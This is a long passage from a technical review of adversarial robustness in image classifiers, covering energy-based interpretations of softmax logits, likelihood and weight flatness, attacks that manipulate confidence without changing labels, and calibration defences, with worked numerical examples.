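Every criterion so far depends on the softmax's class probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they don't reflect the overall level of the logits. Some researchers use that level to estimate the input likelihood, the model's probability for the picture itself. They have measured how attacks change this likelihood and tried to make networks more robust by controlling it.

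### A classifier as an energy-based model

An energy-based model assigns every input a number called its energy, and a lower energy means a more probable input. As Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, the logits of any softmax classifier define such a model. There are two energies, one for a picture paired with a label y and one for the picture alone:

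E(x, y) = −z(y)

E(x) = −log( exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … + exp z(K) )

The input likelihood is p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible pictures. Nobody can compute Z, but it cancels in the ratio of two pictures' likelihoods under the same model, so a picture x′ is exp(E(x) − E(x′)) times as likely as x.

The cross-entropy is the difference between the two energies:

−log p(y) = −z(y) + log( exp z(1) + … + exp z(K) ) = E(x, y) − E(x)

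An attacker can therefore raise the loss by making the pairing of the picture with its true label less likely, by making the picture itself more likely, or both. In the next table, the original logits are (4, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. Each attack ends with a margin of −3.

| | Original | Lower the correct logit | Raise the rival's logit | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | (4, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | (4, 7, 0) | (1, 4, 0) |
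| E(x, y) | −4.00 | 2.00 | −4.00 | −1.00 |
| E(x) | −4.07 | −1.35 | −7.05 | −4.07 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.07 | 3.35 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| Input likelihood, relative to the original | 1 | 0.07 | 20 | 1 |

All three attacks cause an error with a similar loss, but the input likelihoods differ by a factor of up to 300.

The class probabilities do not determine E(x). Adding E(x) to every logit turns the logits into the logarithms of the class probabilities. The labels, probabilities and cross-entropy stay the same for every picture, but the new E(x) is zero everywhere, so all pictures become equally likely. Ordinary training does not favor either version. Zhu, Ma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), tracked E(x) and E(x, y) during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The training updates consistently lowered E(x, y) on attacked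 pictures but sometimes raised and sometimes lowered E(x).

### Which way attacks move the input likelihood

In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (2024), Mirza, Briglia and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained without adversarial training and compared the energies before and after the attack. Their follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), extended the comparison to ImageNet and more attacks.

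| Attack on an ordinary network | E(x) | The attacked picture, under the model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | falls | more likely |
| PGD on the TRADES divergence | falls | more likely |
| One step of the fast gradient sign method | rises | less likely |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | rises | less likely |
| Attacks on the margin or DLR, Square Attack | hardly changes | about as likely |

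E(x) fell further with more PGD steps, up to the maximum of 50 tested. These pictures are more likely only under the model, since photographs do not normally contain such patterns.

Mirza and colleagues explain the results by the gradient each attack follows. Untargeted PGD on cross-entropy follows ∇E(x, y) − ∇E(x), and the second term pushes towards more likely pictures. An attack that lowers the cross-entropy of a chosen wrong class t follows −∇E(x, t) + ∇E(x), so the second term pushes towards less likely pictures.

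But the sign of one term is not enough to explain how an attack changes E(x). With two classes, the untargeted attack and the attack targeted at the other class both lower the margin, so PGD takes the same steps for both. AutoAttack's targeted attack uses DLR instead of cross-entropy, so comparing it with ordinary PGD changes both the targeting and the loss. A targeted attack on the margin hardly changed E(x).

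How far the attack goes past the decision boundary probably matters too. If an attack on an input with logits (4, 1, 0) lowers the correct logit and raises the rival's by equal amounts, E(x) rises from −4.07 to −3.23 when the two tie at (2.5, 2.5, 0). Past this tie, the rival's logit dominates the sum and E(x) falls again, to −4.07 at (1, 4, 0) and −6.00 at (−1, 6, 0). A long PGD run on an undefended network goes far past the boundary, while a single gradient step usually doesn't get as far.

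A system that rejects unlikely inputs would therefore miss many of the pictures that ordinary PGD produces. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), which combines energy-based and adversarial training, lists adversarial pictures among low-density, high-energy inputs. That description is wrong for ordinary PGD, the most common attack, on undefended networks.

### Flat likelihood landscapes

An input likelihood that hardly changes near a picture might be a sign of robustness. Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Landscapes*, measured this flatness with the gradient of log p(x), which is an average of the logits' gradients weighted by the class probabilities:

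∇ log p(x) = p(1)·∇z(1) + p(2)·∇z(2) + … + p(K)·∇z(K)

Their score Φ adds up the length of this gradient, with a minus sign, over points around each test picture. A score closer to zero means a flatter landscape. (Their printed formula for plotting the landscape leaves out two logarithms, but Φ does not depend on it.)

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, small random changes to a picture sharply lowered its likelihood. Adversarial training made the likelihood less sensitive to these changes, as did Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large gradients of the logits. Strengthening either defence reduced the sensitivity further and raised accuracy under PGD attacks.

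Lin and colleagues then trained for flatness directly with AMSReg, which penalises the probability-weighted gradients of the logits and so puts an upper limit on the gradient of log p(x). The table shows results for a ResNet-18. The attack used five PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and ten steps and 25/255 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Training | CIFAR-10: Φ | CIFAR-10: accuracy under PGD | Fashion-MNIST: Φ | Fashion-MNIST: accuracy under PGD |
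|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −13,974 | 0.1% | −12,953 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | −1,055 | 57.5% | −1,258 | 65.2% |
| Jacobian regularisation | −1,945 | 14.7% | −822 | 45.4% |
| AMSReg | −660 | 11.1% | −483 | 46.1% |

AMSReg produced the flattest landscape on both datasets but was much less robust than adversarial training. The attacks were short, so the true accuracies are probably lower. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was trained with a budget of only 3/255 but scored higher than Mądry's network did under a seven-step attack.

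Lin and colleagues found that AMSReg flattened the landscape well in random directions but much less in the direction of a gradient attack. They conclude that flatness matters most in that direction.

Φ also measures the wrong gradient. An attacker needs only to close the gap between the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival. But if the correct class has a probability of 0.94 and the rival 0.05, the rival's gradient gets only 5% of the weight, so its logit could rise steeply without much effect on Φ. The extreme case is the network whose logits are log-probabilities. Its input likelihood is flat in every direction, yet it makes the same errors as the original. A flat input likelihood is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

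Lin and colleagues also suggest that adversarial images exploit the drop in likelihood around real ones. But the histograms they cite show random changes, and Mirza and colleagues later found that untargeted PGD usually raises the likelihood.

### Energy gaps and overfitting

Mirza and colleagues measure the effect of an attack by the energy gap

ΔE(x) = E(x) − E(x*)

where x* is the attacked picture. A positive gap means that the attack made the picture more likely. In eight published CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracies from 49.3% to 70.7% under AutoAttack, the gaps were generally closer to zero in the more robust models.

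This correlation has at least two other possible explanations. The three most robust of the eight models had trained on extra real or generated images, which could improve robustness and shrink the gaps separately. Smaller logits could also explain the smaller gaps. Halving all the logits roughly halves the gap on confident predictions without changing any label, and Ledda and colleagues found that most published robust models are underconfident. Rescaling the models to the same average confidence before measuring the gaps would test this second explanation.

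The gap also changes during training. In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it stayed near zero at first, then fell well below zero as the error on attacked test pictures began to rise, which is the sign of robust overfitting. With TRADES, the gap stayed near zero, and the test error didn't rise in the same way.

A negative gap means that attacks make the training pictures less likely, whereas PGD has the opposite effect on an undefended network. The distance past the boundary can also explain this. An overfitted network still classifies most of its training pictures correctly under attack, so the attack lowers the correct logit without raising another logit above it.

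In the follow-up, Mirza and colleagues found that the gap instead rose sharply during catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can end one-step training. They also found that a method that prevents the collapse produced nearly as many "abnormal" training examples, whose loss falls when the attack is supposed to raise it. Earlier work had blamed the collapse on the number of these examples. Mirza and colleagues found a different change just before the collapse, when some abnormal examples began to appear with high energy and high loss.

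Mirza and colleagues conclude that a distorted decision boundary causes the collapse and that high-energy abnormal examples are a symptom rather than a cause. TRADES and another method produced many of these examples without collapsing.

They explain TRADES's resistance to overfitting by rewriting its divergence term in energies:

KL( p(x) ‖ p(x*) ) = Σ p(k)·[ E(x*, k) − E(x, k) ] + E(x) − E(x*)

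TRADES does not directly control the energy gap, even though the last two terms of the divergence are that gap. Adding a constant to all the logits of the attacked picture changes the gap and changes the sum by the opposite amount, so the divergence stays the same. The small gaps are a by-product of something else in the training.

### Defences that use energy

Evidence from training experiments could do more than correlations to show whether energy matters. Mirza and colleagues' Delta Energy Regularizer, or DER, adds a penalty whenever an attack moves the two energies by more than a tolerance γ:

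penalty = max( √( ΔE(x)² + ΔE(x, y)² ) − γ, 0 )

Here ΔE(x, y) is the corresponding gap for the picture paired with its true label. They report that DER reduces both kinds of overfitting and improves accuracy under AutoAttack. DER brought ΔE(x) close to zero but hardly changed the probability margins of correctly classified pictures, so they attribute these improvements to the smoother energy.

However, the difference between the two gaps is exactly the change in cross-entropy, so limiting both also limits how much the attack can raise the loss. DER may work for that reason, as other penalties on output changes do. Penalising ΔE(x) alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

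Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT), an earlier method from the same group, gives low-energy pictures less weight in training because they seemed to cause overfitting. It multiplies each picture's loss by 1 / log(1 + exp |E(x)|), so a picture with an energy of −2 gets a weight of 0.47 and one with an energy of −10 gets 0.10. The table compares TRADES with the more robust version of WEAT on a ResNet-18.

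| Dataset | PGD, TRADES → WEAT | AutoAttack, TRADES → WEAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.7% → 53.4% | 49.5% → 49.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.5% → 30.9% | 24.3% → 25.6% |
| SVHN | 55.5% → 56.4% | 48.1% → 49.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 21.9% → 24.4% | 17.2% → 18.5% |

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the gain under AutoAttack is about half the gain under PGD. This version of WEAT also differs from TRADES by applying the cross-entropy term to attacked pictures. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, adding the weights to an otherwise identical loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.6% to 25.4%. The follow-up reports that part of WEAT's gain came from making the overall loss smaller, an effect that would not depend on which pictures have low energy.

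Zhu and colleagues' Joint Energy Adversarial Training (JEAT) uses energy in both the attack and the training loss. The attack raises E(x, y), meaning it only lowers the correct class's logit. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual attack on cross-entropy. But raising E(x, y) is not always a sensible objective, because lowering every logit by 2 raises E(x, y) by 2 and leaves all the class probabilities unchanged.

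JEAT then trains the network to make the attacked picture and its true label jointly more likely:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(y | x) − log p(x)

The last term contains Z, so the developer approximates its gradient with pictures that the model generates. Each picture starts as noise or an earlier generated picture and moves towards lower energy in many small steps, with fresh noise added at each step. Training lowers E(x) on the attacked pictures and raises it on the generated ones.

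JEAT succeeds mainly at generating pictures. On CIFAR-10 it labelled 85.2% of unaltered pictures correctly and kept 30.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Mądry's network had kept 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same budget, although Zhu and colleagues describe JEAT's robustness as state of the art. JEAT's accuracy may be lower partly because its training attack takes only one gradient step. Zhu and colleagues give no AutoAttack result, which would be no higher than 30.6% if AutoAttack's cross-entropy search were at least as strong as their PGD attack.

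JEAT improved on JEM, an energy-based training method that Grathwohl and colleagues had reported made classifiers more robust. When Zhu and colleagues attacked the released JEM model in the same way, its accuracy fell to 6.1%. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes JEM's robustness as weak, and replaces JEM's unstable method of generating images with one based on adversarial training.

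### Several meanings of flatness

Researchers also link robustness to flatness in the network's weights, which is a different property from a flat likelihood landscape.

| Study | What changes | What should stay nearly constant |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | pixels, around each picture | log p(x) |
| Mirza and colleagues | pixels, from original to attacked picture | E(x) and E(x, y) |
| Zhu and colleagues | pixels, around each picture | E(x, y) |
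| Stutz and colleagues, 2021 | the network's weights | the loss on attacked pictures |
| Walter and colleagues | the last layer's weights | the loss on a given picture |

The fourth study, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), examines how weight flatness relates to robust overfitting. The fifth, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), uses the flatness of the last layer to derive a limit on what an attacker can do.

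Walter and colleagues count an attack as successful if it raises the loss by more than a chosen threshold, whether or not the label changes. They divide the network into a part that computes features φ from the picture and a last layer with weights w that turns the features into logits. Because the last layer only multiplies the features by w, a small change to φ has the same effect on the logits as some small change to w. If the loss is insensitive to changes in w, it is also insensitive to small changes in the features and therefore in the pixels.

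For cross-entropy, their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is

κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ p(k)·(1 − p(k))

If the attacker changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance δ, the loss rises by at most

δ²·a²·κ / (2r²) + (a term proportional to δ³)

where a is the fastest rate at which the features can change with the pixels and r is the smallest length of φ. The second term remains even when κ is zero, so flatness cannot guarantee robustness at every distance. The bound also assumes that the loss has no slope with respect to w at the picture. For a single picture, that is exactly true only if the correct class has a probability of 1. Walter and colleagues do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

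To test the idea without retraining, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the loss flatter around confidently classified pictures, so very small attacks raised it less. Multiplying the weights is equivalent to changing the temperature, so it cannot change any predicted label. The next table shows the calculation for two pictures and a two-class network.

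| Margin before → after the attack | Loss increase, original logits | Loss increase, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 0.19 | 0.00005 |
| 2 → −1 | 1.19 | 10.0 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the rescaling turns a successful attack on the first picture into a failure. The second picture is misclassified either way, and its loss becomes much worse. Walter and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant as the attack proceeded and then rose sharply. The flat region around each picture was too small to prevent the label from changing.

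They also followed ordinary PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose until the picture reached the decision boundary, then dropped almost to zero while the loss stayed high. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "uncanny valley" and found it across four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The valley follows from the formula for κ. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the sum of p(k)·(1 − p(k)) is 0.12. It rises to 0.54 at the tie (2.5, 2.5, 0), then falls to 0.007 at (−1, 6, 0), where the network is confidently wrong. Flatness of this kind largely measures confidence, so a system that accepted predictions in flat regions would accept the attacker's most confident errors.

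## Experiments that change confidence and keep the label

An attack can also stay entirely on one side of the decision boundary. An underconfidence attack searches the perturbation budget for the input on which the network is least confident, without changing the predicted label:

minimise over allowed δ the confidence at x + δ, provided the label at x + δ equals the label at x

An overconfidence attack maximises the same quantity under the same condition. Neither attack changes the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same, and someone who monitors a system only by counting wrong labels will not notice the attack.

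### What robust accuracy implies about confidence

If an attacker can change a correct label within a given budget, the attacker can also reduce confidence to about one half within that budget while keeping the label correct. Every point on the straight line from the original picture to the attacked one lies within the budget. Along that line, the margin between the correct class and the most probable other class changes continuously from positive to negative, so it must pass through zero. At that point the two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can have more than one half. Just before it, the label is still correct and the confidence is at most slightly above one half.

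Every picture whose label a misclassification attack can change is therefore also vulnerable to an underconfidence attack. The twenty-step attack on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lowered its accuracy by 41.5 points, so on at least 41.5% of all test pictures an attacker could keep the label correct and lower the confidence to about 0.5. A system that rejects answers with confidence below 0.6 would discard all of those correct answers, nearly half of the ones it gives without an attack.

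An attack may lower the network's confidence on an image even when it cannot change the label, so robust accuracy is only an upper limit on how many correct answers keep a confidence above one half. Adversarial training does offer some protection, because confidence in a correct answer equals the likelihood of the correct class. An attack that keeps the correct label therefore cannot push confidence below the worst-case likelihood, which adversarial training tries to raise. Robust accuracy does not measure confidence in wrong answers, because it already counts them as errors.

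### Putting confidence in the wrong order

Galil and El-Yaniv's 2021 Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) lowers a network's confidence when its answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong. The attack takes one gradient step and shrinks the step until the predicted label stays the same. The attacker needs to know which answers are right, but can use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels.

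Galil and El-Yaniv describe one possible victim, a company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants the company to fail would raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default.

To measure the damage, they sort the answers by confidence, accept only the top share and compute the error rate among the accepted answers. Averaging this error rate over all possible shares gives a single score. For a network with an overall error rate e, the score depends only on the order of the answers:

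right answers all ranked first: e + (1 − e)·log(1 − e)

random order: e

wrong answers all ranked first: e − e·log e

EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier that mislabels 22.3% of ImageNet pictures, would score 2.7% if its confidence ranked its answers in the best possible order, 22.3% if the order were random, and 55.8% if it were the worst possible. Without an attack, it scored 6.9%. An attacker with access to the weights raised the score to 55.3%, close to the worst possible, by changing each pixel value by at most 1.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack didn't change the network's overall accuracy, but nearly all of the 20% of answers in which it was most confident were now wrong.

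This attack left the number of errors unchanged but lowered the likelihood of the true classes, raising the network's average cross-entropy from 0.96 to 2.84. A correctly labelled picture has a cross-entropy of only about 0.7 when two classes are nearly tied, so most of the rise probably came from pictures that the network had already mislabelled, where the attack pushed the true class's likelihood close to zero.

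Other ways of estimating uncertainty did not remove the problem. Averaging ten ResNet-50 networks helped against the smallest changes. With a budget of 0.13, the score rose to 13.4% for the ten together and to 26.9% for a single network. With a budget of 1.3, the scores were 51.1% and 55.5%. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off, held up slightly better than ordinary confidence when the attacker lacked the weights. When the attacker had the weights, attacking ordinary confidence often did more damage, as scored with the dropout-based uncertainty, than attacking that uncertainty directly.

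SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide which answers to accept. On CIFAR-10, a version built on VGG-16 accepted answers for 77.8% of images, and 0.67% of the accepted answers were wrong. Under attack, with the accepted share held constant, this error rate rose to 8.29%. The network mislabelled 6.46% of all images, and accepting all of those mistakes would give an error rate of 8.30%, so the attack got almost every mistake accepted.

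### One adversarially trained network under ACE

In their supplement, Galil and El-Yaniv repeat the test on an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples to improve recognition of ordinary pictures. The table gives the average error among accepted answers. Ordering the answers at random would give 22.3% for the ordinary network and 23.4% for the adversarially trained one.

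| Attacker's access | Budget (scale 0 to 255) | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Without the weights | 0.13 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Without the weights | 1.3 | 18.5% | 12.7% |
| Without the weights | 12.8 | 30.1% | 29.6% |
| With the weights | 0.013 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| With the weights | 0.13 | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| With the weights | 1.3 | 55.3% | 57.0% |

Standard adversarial training helps at the smaller budgets, although Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that it brings no significant gain. In four of the six attacked rows, AdvProp prevents more than half of the rise in the score. Against an attacker with the weights and a budget of 0.13, it keeps the order of the answers better than random, while the ordinary network's order is worse than random. But saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase a change of 0.13. At the largest budget for each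 kind of attacker, AdvProp gives no benefit.

They suggest that adversarial training concentrates on inputs with very high loss, which usually lie across the decision boundary and need a larger change to reach. Training with several smaller budgets, or on ACE itself, might therefore help more. Their experiment is also weak evidence about networks like Mądry's, because AdvProp is meant to improve ordinary accuracy.

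### Calibration attacks

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) scores label-preserving attacks by calibration error rather than the order of the answers. An invented example with four right answers and one wrong one shows how much this choice matters.

| | Confidence in the four right answers | Confidence in the wrong answer | Expected calibration error | Most confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
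| No attack | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | right |
| Attack that lowers everything | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.47 | right |
| Attack that reverses the order | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.01 | wrong |

The attack in the second row ruins calibration, yet a user who accepts the most confident 80% of answers still gets only correct ones. The attack in the last row gives the wrong answer the highest confidence. A tester who measures only calibration would record this as an improvement, because the average confidence now nearly matches the 80% accuracy, which makes calibration almost perfect.

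Obadinma and colleagues tested four attacks: an underconfidence attack; an overconfidence attack; a maximum miscalibration attack, which moves confidence in the same directions as ACE; and a random confidence attack, which draws a new target confidence for each picture. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 12.8 out of 255. They adapted Square Attack, which uses the network's output scores but not its weights, and ran it for up to 1,000 steps on 500 test pictures from each dataset.

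The next table gives results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer with 93.5%. Neither was adversarially trained.

| Attack | ResNet-50: average confidence | ResNet-50: calibration error | Transformer: average confidence | Transformer: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
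| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

The underconfidence attack halved the ResNet's average confidence, using a median of 43 queries per picture. It also reduced the average confidence of another ResNet-50, which classified German traffic signs with 97% accuracy, from 0.980 to 0.591.

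The overconfidence attack looks almost harmless in this table, and on the transformer it even improved calibration. This is partly because calibration error equals the error rate when every answer has a confidence of 1, and the ResNet's error rate is only about 12%. An accurate network therefore cannot score badly under an overconfidence attack, even when its confidence no longer distinguishes its few errors from its right answers.

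### The largest possible calibration error

For a network with accuracy q and K classes, Obadinma and colleagues derive the worst calibration error that a label-preserving attack could cause. Confidence in the predicted class can't fall below 1/K, so the gap for right answers is at most 1 − 1/K. For wrong answers it is at most 1. Weighting these gaps by the shares of right and wrong answers gives

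q·(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q)·1 = 1 − q/K

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 this is 0.991, far above the measured 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. But they report that the error levelled off after about 500 steps and rose little more when the attack ran for up to 5,000.

The attack objective is a better explanation. The underconfidence search reduces the gap between the two highest probabilities and stops once it is nearly zero. It can therefore stop at a confidence of 0.5, with two classes sharing all the probability, although the minimum for 100 classes is 0.01. If every right answer ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the calibration error at accuracy q would be 1 − q/2, or 0.56, which is close to the measured value. An attack that spreads the probability over many classes could raise the error further within the same budget.

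Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. On the ResNet, lowering it from about 90% by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it from about 90% to 99% took 36.5. Much of this asymmetry comes from the softmax. With two classes, going from 0.90 to 0.80 means shrinking the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 means widening it by 2.4.

### Access, detection and transfer

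The attack was often weaker when it used the network's gradients. On CIFAR-100, the gradient-based version reduced the ResNet's average confidence only to 0.747, compared with 0.465 for the version without gradients. Obadinma and colleagues explain that the most effective gradient steps tend to change the label, so their method had to hold many of them back. The gradient-based version also took only ten steps. Access to gradients can't make the best possible attack weaker, so these results are a poor guide to the worst case.

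These attacks were usually harder to detect than attacks that change the label. One detector examines the frequencies in a picture and in the network's internal features. On CIFAR-100, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time, it was right 98% of the time against ordinary Square Attack but only 65.5% of the time against the underconfidence version. But on traffic signs, it was still right 93% of the time against the gradient-based underconfidence attack.

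Obadinma and colleagues also tested attacked pictures on networks they were not made for. Pictures made to cause underconfidence in the transformer reduced the ResNet's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.780, or to 0.729 with the gradient-based version of the attack. When the two networks' outputs were averaged, the gradient-based attack still reduced average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637.

In that last result, the pair's labels also changed. The expected calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence. Under the attack, the pair's calibration error was 0.048, so its accuracy was at most 68.5%. Before the attack, its accuracy must have been at least 89.2%. The attacker had kept the transformer's labels, but the pair still lost at least 20 points of accuracy. An attacker who needs accuracy to stay constant must therefore know the target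 well enough to check its labels.

### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues compared nine defences under the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows the transformer's calibration error on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 (pictures of objects in 101 classes) before and after the attack.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100, before → after | Caltech-101, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
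| None | | 0.064 → 0.616 | 0.137 → 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | divides the logits by one number | 0.014 → 0.568 | 0.030 → 0.313 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | predicts a temperature for each picture, after fitting on clean and attacked ones | 0.026 → 0.542 | 0.038 → 0.272 |
| Splines | maps confidence through a fitted curve | 0.023 → 0.405 | 0.035 → 0.071 |
| DCA | penalises the gap between confidence and accuracy in training | 0.024 → 0.565 | 0.039 → 0.345 |
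| SAM | trains for a loss that is flat in the weights | 0.072 → 0.607 | 0.170 → 0.459 |
| AAA | alters the output scores to mislead query attacks | 0.106 → 0.200 | 0.189 → 0.196 |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD pictures | 0.066 → 0.519 | 0.132 → 0.229 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | trains on underconfidence and overconfidence pictures | 0.026 → 0.537 | 0.048 → 0.316 |
| Compression scaling | moves every confidence into a high range | 0.044 → 0.137 | 0.025 → 0.068 |

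On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling gives the best calibration before the attack but hardly any protection against it. Developers choose the temperature using unaltered images, so it can't be right for images on which the attack has halved the model's confidence.

Adversarial training reduced the damage on both datasets and on the traffic signs, where it cut the error after the attack from 0.519 to 0.320. It also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from about 94% to 88.6%. On the traffic signs and CIFAR-100, the error is still too large to rely on the confidence scores.

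Obadinma and colleagues used a light form of adversarial training, though, with few steps to protect accuracy and calibration. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, the training attack took three steps, each about a thirtieth of its budget of 0.1. It could therefore move a pixel by only about 0.01 from its random starting point, whereas the test attack could move it by 0.05. A stronger version might do better than this row shows.

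Obadinma and colleagues also tested three adversarially trained networks from near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100. These were generally the most resistant of the defended models, but their calibration was poor even without an attack. The researchers conclude that these networks are unsuitable wherever calibration matters.

Poor calibration without an attack is often easy to fix, since a single temperature can correct a network that is underconfident throughout. A fairer test would recalibrate the robust networks before attacking them. This could make them look less resistant, because part of their apparent resistance may come from their low initial confidence. An average confidence of 0.40 has less room to fall than one of 0.70.

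### Why training on calibration attacks did little

Calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT) trains a network on images made by the kind of attack it is meant to stop, yet it did worse than ordinary adversarial training on both datasets. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that the network learns less from these images because they never change its predicted label.

The mixture of training pictures probably also affects CAAT's results. CAAT attacks each picture twice, once to lower the confidence and once to raise it, and adds the two losses. When the network's answer is right, the overconfidence attack raises the correct class's likelihood, which lowers the loss, so the network learns almost nothing from that picture. The other picture comes from the gradient-based underconfidence attack, which was the weaker version in most of the tests. CAAT's poor results are therefore weak evidence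 against training on underconfident inputs in general.

### Defences that repair the number but not the order

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues also designed, had the lowest error after the attack on both datasets. It divides the confidence scale into 15 equal bins and usually moves all answers into the top three or four. When it uses the top three, every answer has a confidence of at least 0.80.

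This alone limits the calibration error. At 93.8% accuracy, the worst case has every right answer at a confidence of 0.80 and every wrong one at 1, which gives 0.938 × 0.20 + 0.062 × 1 = 0.25. No label-preserving attack can push the error above that, however vulnerable the underlying network is. A program that reported a confidence of 0.938 for every picture would have a calibration error near zero under every such attack, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

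Compression scaling is more informative than that if it preserves the order of the answers, but it then also preserves any order the attacker has imposed. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that a user could still discard the lowest-ranked answers, assuming that wrong answers start with low confidence and that raising it is slow. Galil and El-Yaniv's results count against this assumption, at least when the attacker has the weights, because nearly all of the most confident answers in their test were wrong. A fixed threshold of 0.6 wouldn't help either, because it would accept every answer.

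AAA slightly changes the output scores so that an attacker who relies on them searches in the wrong direction, and the attack in the table is of that type. An attacker with the weights could bypass the altered scores, as they could with random logit scaling. AAA also made calibration worse before any attack. On Caltech-101, its calibration error barely changed under attack, but only because it was already 0.189.

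None of these defences settles whether a network's confidence can stay useful under attack. A convincing test would measure both calibration error and the error rate among accepted answers against an attacker who knows the defence.

### Training on underconfident inputs

*Inverse adversarial training* omits the overconfident half of CAAT. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) defines an attack that searches for noise that makes confidence as low as possible while the prediction is correct. The network then trains on the results. Because the attack requires a correct prediction, it doesn't address the confidence of wrong answers.

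The attack replaces the strict condition on the label with a sum of two terms. One is an ordinary recognition loss, such as cross-entropy, which favours the right label, and the other lowers the confidence. When the label is right, the two terms pull the same probability p in opposite directions, so their relative weight decides where the search ends. If the second term were simply w times the confidence, for example, the search would minimise

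−log p + w·p

which is lowest at p = 1/w when w is at least 1. With w = 2 the search aims for a confidence of 0.5, and with w = 1 it raises the confidence to 1 and becomes an overconfidence attack. At w = 4 the target is 0.25, where the label may or may not still be right. The paper describes the first term as guaranteeing a correct prediction, but a penalty of this kind only encourages one. A developer would still have to check the label of each attacked picture.

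*Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* (Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks adversarially trained against misclassification remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks. Ledda and colleagues argue instead that such training already protects uncertainty estimates. The reported vulnerability is consistent with the argument about straight lines, since no current CIFAR-10 network keeps all its labels under attack.

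They introduce two underconfidence attacks. One creates ambiguity between two classes, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads the uncertainty over all classes. Successful attacks of each kind on a ten-class network might produce these results.

| | Ambiguous pair | Spread over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.49 | 0.099 |
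| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| Label | right | right |

After the first attack, a person checking the picture still knows that it probably belongs to one of two classes. The second attack leaves almost no information in the output, although an error count would record a success for the network in both cases. A rejection threshold of 0.4 would accept the first output and reject the second, so testing with only the pair attack could make a system look safer than it is.

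Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared their attacks with the best earlier ones on six architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The seven datasets included MNIST, CIFAR, ImageNet, radar images and medical images. One of their attacks did best in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and architecture they tried, often by a wide margin. Earlier estimates of how well networks keep their confidence under attack were therefore probably too favourable.

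Their defence, underconfidence adversarial training (UAT), trains on these attacks instead of PGD. On CIFAR-10, it was the most robust method against every underconfidence attack they tested. Against misclassification attacks, it matched or beat ordinary adversarial training with half as many gradient steps, which account for most of the computation in adversarial training.

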